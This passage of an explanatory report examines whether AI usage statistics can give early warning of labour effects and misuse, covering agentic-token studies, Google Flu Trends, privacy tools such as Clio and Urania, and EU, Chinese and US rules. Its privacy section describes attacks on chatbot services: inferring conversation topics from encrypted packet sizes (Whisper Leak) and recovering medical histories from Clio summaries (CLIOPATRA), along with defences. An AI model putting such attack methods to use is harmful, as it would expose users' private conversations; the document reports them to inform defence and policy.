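That paper, by Borri and colleagues, also contains the strongest test so far of whether token data anticipate an outside effect. It compares agentic traffic with 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 listed American companies. OpenRouter's data don't show which of these companies use agents, so the researchers inferred each company's exposure from its share price. For each company, they fitted this equation to 26 weeks of data:

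company's return = *a* + *β* × growth in agentic tokens + *b* × market return + error.

The coefficient *β*, which they call the agentic beta, is high if the company's shares tend to beat the market in weeks when the number of agentic tokens grows quickly. They recalculated it every month and checked how many new jobs the company advertised over the following months.

A beta one standard deviation higher predicted 2.11% lower growth in job advertisements over six months and 3.20% over nine, after adjusting for industry, size, profitability and similar factors. The average company in the sample posted 334 advertisements a month, so 2.11% is about seven fewer. Over three months the difference was only 0.87% and could easily have been due to chance, so the effect takes months to appear, which would leave time for a warning.

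Total AI use was a much weaker predictor. The researchers repeated the test with a broad measure that combines growth in all tokens, spending and daily users, taken from Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski's *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). On its own, exposure to this measure predicted lower growth in advertisements only at nine months, and that relation disappeared once they included the agentic beta. Someone who watched only OpenRouter's total traffic would therefore have missed most of the signal.

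Borri and colleagues also ran an event study comparing companies before and after the release of Claude Code 2.0. They fixed each company's beta on 26 September 2025, three days before the release. Companies with high and low betas showed no significant difference in the growth of their advertisements before the release, but high-beta companies had lower growth in every month afterwards through June 2026. Each additional standard deviation of exposure predicted 4.73% lower growth over six months and 4.33% over nine. Over six months, advertisements rose by about 1.4% in the quarter of companies with the lowest betas and fell by about 6.3% in the quarter with the highest.

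The decline was concentrated in junior and mid-level jobs, with no significant change for senior ones. Advertised wages did not fall.

The event study measures the effect of the release only if both groups of companies would have followed the same path without it. Their similar record before September supports this assumption, but something else, such as weaker demand for their products, may have hurt high-beta companies from October on. Share prices also reflect expectations, so a high beta may partly identify companies that investors already expected to hire less.

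The betas are noisy. The 26 weeks before the release include the surge in agentic traffic in May 2025 and its collapse in June, so the event study partly depends on how share prices happened to move during those few weeks. The monthly analysis gave similar results with windows of 20 to 34 weeks, which is somewhat reassuring.

The pattern across industries is harder to explain. The estimates were close to zero for technology and telecom companies and largest for health companies. If agents caused the decline in advertisements, the effect should probably have been clearest in software, because coding accounts for about a third of OpenRouter's tokens. Standard measures of how exposed an occupation is to AI didn't predict where advertisements would fall either.

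The relation also held only for agents that run on closed models, with an estimated effect close to zero for open-weight models. Open-weight models now handle most of OpenRouter's tokens, so the platform's total agentic traffic may mostly reflect use that had little or no predictive value.

The study's main limitation for early warning is that it compares companies with one another. Its monthly analysis removes anything that affects all companies at once, so it can't show that a surge in agentic traffic precedes a fall in hiring across the economy. It also doesn't help much with individual companies, because the beta alone explains only about 1% of the variation in the growth of advertisements after the release. A labour ministry could use it to choose a large group of companies to survey, but not to predict layoffs at any one of them.

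### The failure of Google Flu Trends

The best-documented attempt to build a warning system from usage logs is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu activity from internet searches. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how it worked. They counted weekly searches for 50 million common queries and tested how well each one, by itself, matched the CDC's figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness in nine regions. They then combined the 45 best queries and fitted a single equation:

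logit(*P*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(*Q*),

where *P* is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, *Q* is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries, and logit(*P*) is the natural logarithm of *P* ÷ (1 − *P*).

They tested the equation on 42 weeks of data they had not used to build it. The average correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.97, and the estimates came out one to two weeks before the CDC's reports. This test was more careful than any the alarm rule above has had, but the system still failed in use.

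*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Flu Trends estimates with a decade of official data. The estimates explained 91% of the variation in the national figures during the period Google used to build the model, and 64% afterwards. During the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, Flu Trends registered only 3% of the excess illness that doctors reported. Google then built a new model with data from the start of the pandemic (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*).

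The new model made the opposite error. In the 2012/13 season it estimated 2.7 times the actual excess illness, and it put the start of the national epidemic eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late. The early start was a false alarm that could be mistaken for a successful warning, since the estimates crossed the threshold before there was an epidemic to detect. The correlation with official data stayed high that season, so a test based on correlation alone would have missed the problem.

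*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* follows up a March 2014 *Science* paper in which the same researchers gave two causes for Flu Trends' errors. The first was "big data hubris", the assumption that a huge dataset can replace traditional data instead of adding to it. Google had left the CDC's recent reports out of its estimates, although a simple projection from three-week-old reports was more accurate than Flu Trends. Google was also matching 50 million queries to only 1,152 data points, so some were bound to fit by chance. Searches about high school basketball correlated well with flu because both peak in winter.

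The second was "algorithm dynamics", meaning changes to the search engine. For example, Google had begun to suggest flu treatments to people who searched for flu. This probably increased flu-related searches even when flu cases had not risen.

Kandula and Shaman (2019) judge Flu Trends more favourably in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*. They point out that the CDC's first figures each week were also wrong, because some clinics reported late. When they corrected Flu Trends with the previous weeks' CDC data, its error fell by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012/13. Adding the corrected estimates to the official data also improved forecasts for the following weeks in most regions. Flu Trends was therefore useful as a supplement to the official data, which is how its creators had described it.

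### Which faults apply to token data

Platform changes are at least as serious a problem for token data. A new tokeniser, a free trial or a different default for reasoning effort can alter the count as much as a real change in demand. As with Google's search suggestions, companies make these changes for their customers, without considering researchers who use the data.

An analyst could also mistake a chance match for a warning sign. OpenRouter's traffic can be divided by hundreds of models and by task, country and unit, but the agentic series of Borri and colleagues has only 21 monthly values. At least one of the many possible series will almost certainly seem to have predicted any event of interest. Leaving out official data is an easier mistake to avoid, since an analyst can combine token counts with the Census Bureau's survey of AI use.

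Manipulation doesn't seem to have affected Flu Trends, but it is a real risk for token counts, as the employee leaderboards showed.

A token count directly records the use of a model, while a search for "fever" is only indirect evidence of flu. This advantage helps with measuring AI use, but much less with predicting its effects on jobs. The CDC's weekly flu figures exposed the errors in Flu Trends, but nothing similar exists for misuse, so a faulty misuse signal could go unnoticed for years.

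### Measuring the present is not forecasting

Flu Trends estimated the current week's flu level rather than forecasting future levels, and its head start came entirely from the CDC's reporting delay. Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) calls it an early example of "nowcasting". Varian and Choi's *Predicting the Present with Google Trends* (2009) notes that searches for cars in early March can help estimate that month's car sales, which official statistics report only in mid-April.

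In the earlier formula for lead time, T − D, a nowcast has a T of zero. It gives no notice before the event, but it can still arrive before the official figure. Microsoft's latest adoption figures took almost twelve weeks to appear. A good estimate from token data that was ready after one week would arrive almost eleven weeks sooner. That could help a ministry tracking a slow economic change, but not a provider facing a misuse campaign that lasts a few days.

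October's alarm was also a nowcast, because it showed that the agentic share had already risen. To treat it as a forecast that the share would pass half, we would have to assume that the rise would continue, and that assumption would have been wrong in May.

### How to set up a fair test

The people running a test should write down the data series, the alarm rule, the event and the deadline before the test period begins. A source outside the platform should identify the event. Pervaiz and colleagues had two epidemiologists mark the outbreaks in CDC data, then checked whether alarms based on Google's data came early. A test must also count false alarms. In their study, one group of rules gave early alarms 76% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 28%. Another group lowered that rate to 18%, but gave early alarms only 55% of the time.

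A test of alarms for AI diffusion could cover 40 countries for a year. An alarm might count as correct if Microsoft's AI User Share rose by at least two percentage points in the next quarter. Suppose such a rise occurs in 32 of the 160 country-quarters, alarms precede 16 of them, and another 13 alarms are false. An alarm would then be right 55% of the time, compared with 20% for one issued at random. But a popular new model could raise AI use in dozens of countries at once, so the 160 cases would provide much less evidence than 160 independent ones.

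Beating a random guess is also too easy a test. The traffic data add nothing unless the alarm does better than both a forecast that continues the last quarter's trend and one based on the dates of model releases.

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) compares language models' live estimates of 14 economic indicators with a demanding standard, the consensus of forecasts collected by Bloomberg. On average, the models improved on the consensus for only three indicators. Choosing the best model for each indicator in hindsight inflates that number to ten, which the paper treats as an upper limit because nobody could have known in advance which model to choose.

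The testers should also save the data as they stood on the day of each alarm, because companies revise their counts and OpenRouter relabels its keys every month. Kandula and Shaman could reassess Flu Trends fairly only because someone had archived the CDC's first figures. Outside teams could compete on the same saved data, as they did in the CDC's contest to predict the flu season (Fogel 2015, *Forecasting the Flu*).

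There is no official count of misuse to predict, so a provider could have an independent team run mock campaigns at times unknown to its investigators, varied enough in size and method to resemble real ones. It could then measure how many campaigns the investigators found, how long each took to find, and how many innocent customers they investigated.

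## Privacy limits and private aggregation

Outside testers of a provider's warning system need some of its traffic data, which can expose customers even without the text of their requests. Anthropic used request metadata to trace part of DeepSeek's distillation campaign to particular researchers, and the same kind of metadata could identify people who have done nothing wrong.

### What metadata can reveal

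Timing, volume and choice of model can together reveal a company's plans. If a mergers law firm that normally sends a few hundred requests a day runs agents through three nights, a rival might guess that one of the firm's clients is about to announce a deal. A bank that moves its traffic from a cheap chat model to an expensive coding model is probably starting a software project. Removing the bank's name from the records may not hide its identity, because someone who knows when its offices closed and its systems went down could recognise the pattern.

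Token counts can also reveal something about content. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers inferred the target language of a translation from the total number of output tokens, which every billing record contains.

Publishing totals protects customers only if each total covers enough of them. Suppose a table lists tokens by country, model and task, and only one firm in Iceland uses a certain model for legal work. That cell then shows that firm's usage. Leaving it blank doesn't help if the table also gives Iceland's total, because a reader can subtract the other cells. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives an example with 100 conversations. If 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, the one remaining conversation must show high frustration.

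### Guessing topics from encrypted traffic

The main experiment in *Whisper Leak* concerns an observer with no access to any provider's records, such as an internet company or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. Encryption hides the text of a chatbot's answer but not its length, since

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant.

Most chatbots send their answers a few words at a time, so an observer can record a long sequence of sizes and arrival times for each answer.

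McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether such sequences reveal what the user asked about. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to 28 models, with small changes in spacing. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the money-laundering questions from packet sizes and timing, and tested them on 20 versions not used in training.

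The score averages the classifier's precision over all levels of sensitivity. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and random guessing would score about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82–84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71–78%).

Only a small share of real traffic concerns any one sensitive topic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case with 10,000 harmless conversations for each target conversation. For 17 models, they report that a classifier could catch 20% of the targets with 100% precision.

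That projection is much less certain than it looks. For several models, precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to catch half of the targets. A single false alarm among about 2,340 harmless test questions would produce exactly that drop, so the test probably contained about that many. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce no false alarms in such a test about one time in ten, yet its precision would be only 2% with 10,000 harmless questions for every target. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. But they tested only single questions, and an observer who followed one person over many conversations could be more confident.

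They began warning the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of the answer, and Mistral does something similar, according to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*.

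*Whisper Leak* measured three possible defences on GPT-4o mini, a model that remained unusually easy to read:

| Defence | Score before, % | Score after, % | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5 | 92.9 | Slightly larger messages |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2 | 94.8 | Less smooth display |
| Injecting fake packets | 98.1 | 93.3 | Two to three times the data |

None of these defenses removes the leak, though McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes the attack impractical for now. Padding also makes network operators less useful as a source of warnings. An operator could have used the same method to estimate how many people were asking about explosives, without a provider's help. But it could also have used the method to find conversations about political dissent, so padding is probably worth the loss of this source.

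### How Clio summarises conversations

Providers hold the text of users' requests, such as one asking Claude for help with a letter to a landlord about a damp flat. They want to learn from this text without having staff read it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential tool that Anthropic built for this.

1. A model reads the conversation and extracts its features, which Clio calls facets. One might be the task, "draft a complaint to a landlord". The model has instructions to leave out names and other private details.
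2. Another model turns the task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm groups descriptions with similar numbers. The letter might join a cluster of other housing disputes.
3. Clio drops every cluster that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and short summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
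5. A further model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Clio then sorts the clusters into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to housing complaints.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no private information remained in the final clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, cheap enough to repeat every week.

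Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights and has opened it to some outsiders. In a pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The specialists could not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

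Others doubt that such protections are enough. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient conversations they targeted. They argue that the Imperial audit did not consider attackers with the same abilities. Anthropic accepts that such an attack is possible but considers it far too difficult to be worth the effort. The Imperial result is good evidence about the risk from people who have only the published data, but much weaker evidence about the risk from a well-prepared attacker.

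Privacy protection also makes mistakes harder to find. If a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong, and nobody can check the answer against the text. Anthropic warns that the summaries sometimes overstate safety issues. An analyst who treats a growing cluster of "concerning" conversations as an alarm might therefore be reacting to the way the question was worded rather than to real problems.

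### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record, however clever the attack. A method *M* that includes some randomness satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ by one record and any set of possible results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, adding one person's record can make any published result at most e^0.5 (about 1.65) times as likely. A δ above 0 allows a small probability of exceeding that limit.

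Suppose a provider wants to publish how many people in a country used a new model. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the provider can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1 ÷ ε. The standard deviation of the noise is

√2 ÷ ε = √2 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 2.8.

For a true count of 10,000, the noise causes a negligible error of about 0.03%. For a true count of 3, the noise is almost as large as the count. The published number then has an 11% chance of being zero or less, and a true count of zero has the same chance of being published as 3 or more.

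Token totals need much more noise because one account can send billions of tokens. The provider first has to cap how many tokens each account can add to the total. With the cap of 1 billion tokens a week suggested earlier for rankings, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 billion tokens. That would change OpenRouter's weekly total of 250 trillion by about 0.001%. For a model with 9 million tokens, like the one near the top of OpenRouter's growth list in early December, the noise would be more than 300 times the real traffic.

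Each new publication weakens the privacy protection. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so 52 weekly counts at 0.5 each give a total of 26, which guarantees almost no privacy to someone who appears in all of them. To keep the year's total at 0.5, the provider would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 147 to each weekly count. That is small for a country with 100,000 users but too large for one with 500. The provider could add less noise to the smaller country's counts if it published them less often, but its warnings would then arrive later.

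### Differential privacy for chat logs

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) extends differential privacy from counts to summaries like Clio's, which are harder to protect. The system, built at Google, groups conversations with a differentially private algorithm and adds noise to the size of each group. It then samples conversations from each sufficiently large group, and a model picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the summary from the most frequent keywords without seeing the conversations. The privacy guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a model's ability to remove private details.

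Liu and colleagues compared the results with those of a simplified Clio that had no formal privacy guarantee. The total ε in the table includes 1 for the group sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Share of topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high" setting gives weak privacy compared with the count example, since one conversation could make a result up to e⁵, or about 148, times as likely. Yet it lost more than nine-tenths of the topics, with the number of groups falling from about 3,700 at the lowest privacy setting to 300 at the highest. Language models that judged the summaries preferred Urania's 62–70% of the time, but both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when scored separately, so the preference is little evidence that either system is good.

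Liu and colleagues could not determine which topics disappeared. Rare topics are the most likely to have been lost, and any new use of AI starts out rare. A use too new to have a keyword also can't be named in a summary. Urania protects each conversation separately, so someone who discusses an illness with a chatbot every day has less protection than ε indicates.

Google used Urania to study how people generate images (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026). *SHIP* (2026) compares five differentially private methods, including Urania, and notes that existing work mostly publishes counts for one attribute at a time. If the counts for a topic and a country both rise in the same week, these separate counts don't show whether the new conversations on that topic came from that country.

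### Why misuse detection needs different rules

Differential privacy is incompatible with naming a culprit. Suppose a detector names a malicious account 95% of the time when the account's records are in the log. Without those records it would never name the account, so the formula requires

0.95 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ.

δ would have to be at least 0.95, which is no protection at all. This is true of any detector that works, because its output must depend heavily on what one customer did.

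Anthropic handled the conflict by running Clio under two sets of rules. For safety work, it turned off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and it let a few authorised staff link clusters to accounts. This uncovered a network of accounts producing search engine spam, although no single conversation broke the usage rules. Staff reviewed the accounts before banning them, because Anthropic doesn't ban anyone based on a cluster alone.

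The research rules would hide small campaigns. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used the tool on 250,000 conversations from one week and found that requests violating the company's election policies made up about 0.002%. If that share applies to the whole sample, that is five conversations. A minimum group size of 50 would have removed them, and noise at ε = 0.5 would have made it hard to tell whether the number had doubled.

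Sampling alone can hide a campaign. The fake-news operation in Bangladesh described earlier sent about 100 batches of requests. If each batch was one conversation, and a provider sampled 250,000 conversations out of 100 million, the sample would include an average of 0.25 conversations from the campaign.

A minimum group size would not hide a distillation campaign with thousands of accounts, but the cluster's summary might describe it only as many people wanting help with data analysis. The summary would leave out the shared payment methods and network addresses that exposed the campaigns.

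The two purposes therefore need different access rules:

| | Tracking diffusion | Detecting misuse |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst studies | Large groups | Single accounts and the links between them |
| Small groups | Removed or blurred | Kept |
| Who can see the results | Researchers or the public | A few authorised investigators |
| Main protection | Minimum sizes and noise | Access logs, deletion dates and review before a ban |

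When a research run finds a group of violations, Anthropic sends the aggregated result to its safety team. The team then knows where to look, without the researchers having seen any accounts.

### Contracts that forbid storage

Some customers' contracts require zero data retention. Automated systems can check these customers' requests as they arrive, but the provider can't review them later. *Clio* excluded these customers from its analysis, so their conversations were missing from both the usage statistics and the search for misuse.

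Anthropic ended this arrangement for many users of its strongest models on 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of storage and argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Staff can't read the stored text by default, but reviewers can open it in cases such as an automated alert. A log they can't alter records each access.

In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a test of Private Safety Processing, in which content stays on the customer's machines or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. Software looks for patterns across related requests. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the details and can choose to share them. Images flagged as possible child abuse material remain an exception, because American law requires OpenAI to report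 them.

Anthropic then moved closer to this model. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system, designed with more than 100 customers, that can keep the logs in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software searches the logs for serious misuse and stolen credentials and sends alerts to the customer. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026, and eligible customers could keep zero retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was ready.

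Alerting the customer works well when an API key has been stolen, because the key's owner can best recognise the misuse. But it could help a customer who is the culprit evade detection. A front company for a distillation campaign, for example, would learn that it had been noticed and could move to new accounts. Limiting the system to established companies reduces this risk. The system also creates work for honest customers, who now have to staff the review of alerts themselves, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

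Campaigns spread over several customers are harder to detect, because software that searches one customer's log at a time can't find accounts that work together across logs. To find them, the provider would have to compare some limited signal from each log, such as an encrypted form of a payment identifier. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, proposes secure hardware that can prove to outsiders which program is processing the data. The talk lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Appeals are difficult because an investigator who knows only that an alert was "severe" will struggle to judge them.

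### What counts as anonymous

European data-protection law covers information about identifiable people, and truly anonymous statistics fall outside it. Replacing a name with an account number is therefore not enough if someone can still work out who holds the account. Anthropic's appendix uses three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators:

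- No combination of attributes should be unique to one person. A table with a single user in one cell fails this test.
- Nobody should be able to match the data with information about the same person elsewhere. A cell might fail if its only user has blogged about using that model.
- The data should not support a specific conclusion about an individual. If every account in a small clinic's group asks about the same illness, the group reveals something about each member.

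A large group can fail the third test, so a minimum size alone doesn't make a table anonymous. These rules protect people rather than companies. Anthropic treats exposure of a firm's product plans as a matter of commercial confidentiality, and a regulator that collected traffic data would need separate rules to protect trade secrets.

### Letting outsiders query the logs

The main argument for outside access is that providers choose which questions to ask about their own products. In the Anthropic pilot, the researchers chose the questions and were free to publish inconvenient results. They received only descriptions and counts for groups of conversations, never the conversations themselves. Anthropic could review the material for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules. It altered or removed 2–3% of the groups in each study and told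 the researchers why.

Those review rights are reasonable for a study of how people work with AI. They would be less acceptable in an inquiry into whether the provider had missed a misuse campaign, because the provider could withhold the evidence as confidential. An authority could demand more and compare several providers. But an authority that can ask which accounts belong to a suspicious group can ask the same about journalists or protesters, so its power to identify people would need tighter limits than its access to statistics.

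The pilot was also too slow to provide warnings. It began in February 2026, used conversations from April and May, and produced its first public results on 26 August, about three months after the last of those conversations. Anthropic found the process expensive, partly because staff reviewed every group description by hand.

A standing set of approved questions, which the provider answers automatically every week, would be much faster, but it would weaken one of the pilot's protections. Anthropic considers it safe to release several studies partly because each uses a new random sample from a different period. It says it would reconsider if it supported research that follows usage over time, which an early-warning series has to do. The provider could publish weekly figures for large groups, with enough noise to cover the whole year's figures, and leave small groups to investigators. Each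 of their searches would go into a log that someone outside the company can inspect.

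## How usage statistics could inform governance

A government can publish a usage figure, attach legal duties to it, ask a company to explain it, or act on it in an emergency. A figure accurate enough for one of these purposes may be useless for another, because the purposes differ in how much delay is acceptable and how much harm a mistake would cause.

| What the figure triggers | Example | Acceptable delay | Cost of a mistake |
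|---|---|---|---|
| Public information | A monthly count of tokens by country | Weeks or months | A misleading chart, which the publisher can correct |
| A legal threshold | Extra duties for services with many users | Months | Lasting duties for the wrong company, or none for the right one |
| An inquiry | A regulator asks why a laboratory's internal use has tripled | Days or weeks | Some wasted staff time |
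| An emergency response | A provider suspends accounts during a cyberattack | Minutes or hours | Innocent customers lose their service |

Traffic data are best used to prompt inquiries, because a regulator can tolerate many false alarms if each one leads only to a phone call. In European law, however, user numbers mostly serve as thresholds.

### Two European thresholds

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". According to *Article 51* in the AI Act Service Desk's official online edition of the law, a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model with an equivalent impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

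Five of the seven criteria describe the model itself, such as its number of parameters and its test results. The other two concern its use. Under the first, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU. The second is the number of registered end users, with no threshold. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows no change to either criterion.

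Passing 10,000 business users doesn't impose any duties by itself, since the Commission still has to decide whether they apply. The Commission may not know that a model has passed that number. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission when a model meets the capability condition, but doesn't require them to report how many users it has. Developers must also keep technical documentation, including the model's energy consumption, but the required minimum includes no usage figures.

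The wording also causes problems. If a cloud company offers a model to 10,000 business customers, the model has literally been "made available" to all of them, even if nobody uses it. An open-weight model that 10,000 firms have downloaded may have no registered users.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, has a simpler threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", making it the first chatbot to fall under the law's strictest rules. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the services declared their own user numbers.

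OpenAI declared 159.1 million users, but only for ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these are a fraction of the people who use the chatbot, and that many conversations never search the web. They call it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right, but argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function's risks anyway, as a system related to the search engine.

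The designation also took a long time. OpenAI disclosed 120.4 million search users in October 2025, almost three times the threshold, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). The Commission designated ChatGPT ten months later, and the new duties apply from January 2027, some 15 months after the disclosure. Faster data would hardly have helped, because much of the dispute was about whether a chatbot that writes its own answers counts as a search engine. In the earlier condition for a useful warning, T − D > R, the response time R was very long even though the data delay D was small.

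The designation may still improve the data. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. These researchers could ask for usage records that no voluntary pilot would release, but only for research on risks the law lists.

### What a token threshold would change

A token threshold would measure how much a model is used instead of how many customers it has. Suppose 2,000 companies each use a billion tokens a day on one model, and 50 million people each use 3,000 tokens a month on another. The first model has too few business users to meet the AI Act's presumption, while the second would exceed the DSA's threshold. But the first processes 2 trillion tokens a day, 400 times as many as the second's 5 billion.

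Neither customer counts nor token counts show which model is riskier. One model might give 50 million people the same false answer about an election, and another might power a flawed agent that handles payments for 2,000 companies. A token threshold would at least flag heavily automated use that a customer count misses.

A fixed token threshold would quickly become outdated. OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens in 51 weeks, doubling about every nine weeks. A model growing at that rate would pass a threshold ten times its current traffic in about seven months, which is less time than the Commission took to designate ChatGPT. A rule covering, for example, the ten models with the most traffic in the EU would adjust as the market grew.

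Companies could also dispute which tokens count toward a threshold. The 20-turn agent described earlier would register 580,000 input tokens if cached input is included, but only 48,000 if it is excluded. Estimated computation would be a more reliable unit. The Commission could calculate it even for closed models, because the AI Act already requires developers to document a model's architecture and number of parameters.

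The change might not need a new law. Article 52 allows the Commission to update the criteria in Annex XIII, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, keeps that power. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this by three more. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* also mentions that thresholds could take into account the number of users a model may affect. It would be sensible to add inference compute as one criterion among several, so that a high figure leads the Commission to examine a model but doesn't automatically impose duties.

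### China's metering standards

China publishes national token totals without a public definition of what they include, but that may change. On 20 November 2026, Liu Liehong said that the National Data Administration (国家数据局) would improve standards for measuring and billing tokens and for assessing the quality of token services. Some of the groundwork began that spring, when a national committee asked for comments on 22 draft standards for data terms. The terms include "token", according to China Daily's *Opinions sought for data terms standards* (2026).

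A good standard would require companies to report new input, cached input, reasoning and visible output separately. It would also state whether calls between a company's own services count, and who reports a request that passes through several companies. Statisticians could then compare Alibaba's figures with ByteDance's, and could much more easily explain a jump like the one between March and June 2026.

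The standard would make the old series comparable with the new one only if the agency also published at least one month counted both ways. If the old method gave 500 trillion tokens a day and the new one 800 trillion, analysts could multiply earlier figures by 1.6 to link the two series. This assumes that the ratio had been stable, which is doubtful because agents increase the share of cached input.

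A metering standard also cannot show what the tokens were used for. A billing standard may leave out models that firms run on their own machines, since nobody bills those tokens. If provincial officials came to treat token output as a measure of success, Goodhart's law would apply to them as it did to Meta's employees. In the same speech, Liu mentioned the need to avoid low-quality duplicate construction, so the agency seems aware that the industry could build for the sake of building.

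The fields in the standard determine how much it would help the state monitor individuals. A company can report totals without naming any customer. If the standard required a verified customer number on every billing record, an agency that obtained the records could follow one person or firm across every provider.

### American rules on who may rent computing power

American proposals have focused on who uses computing power rather than how much they use. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to check their customers, to prevent foreign attackers from using American services (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, 2024). A summary by the law firm Akin, *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, describes significant duties to verify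 customers, monitor them and report to the government. The duties would also apply to foreign resellers.

The proposal appears to have stalled. It was based on two executive orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and one from 2023 on AI, and President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. In March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI rules, still listed the proposal as unfinished, and no final version seems to have followed.

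Even a final rule might not have covered ordinary requests to hosted models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal concerned services on which a customer can run software "that is not predefined". That clearly includes renting chips to run an open-weight model but probably not sending prompts to Claude, though the latter is less clear if the provider's tools let an agent write and run its own programs.

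Newer measures focus on foreign access to chips. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to export-controlled technology. It was still moving through Congress at the end of July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). On 16 November the department issued an interim rule to limit access to advanced AI chips and servers from certain countries, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

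Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). Voluntary reports can help with individual cases, but they are a poor basis for statistics because a company that files none may have found no misuse, not looked for any, or chosen not to report it.

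These measures leave two gaps. A foreign company that can't rent American chips may still buy an American model's answers through a reseller, as happened in the distillation campaigns. And checks on foreign customers don't cover how an American laboratory uses its own unreleased models.

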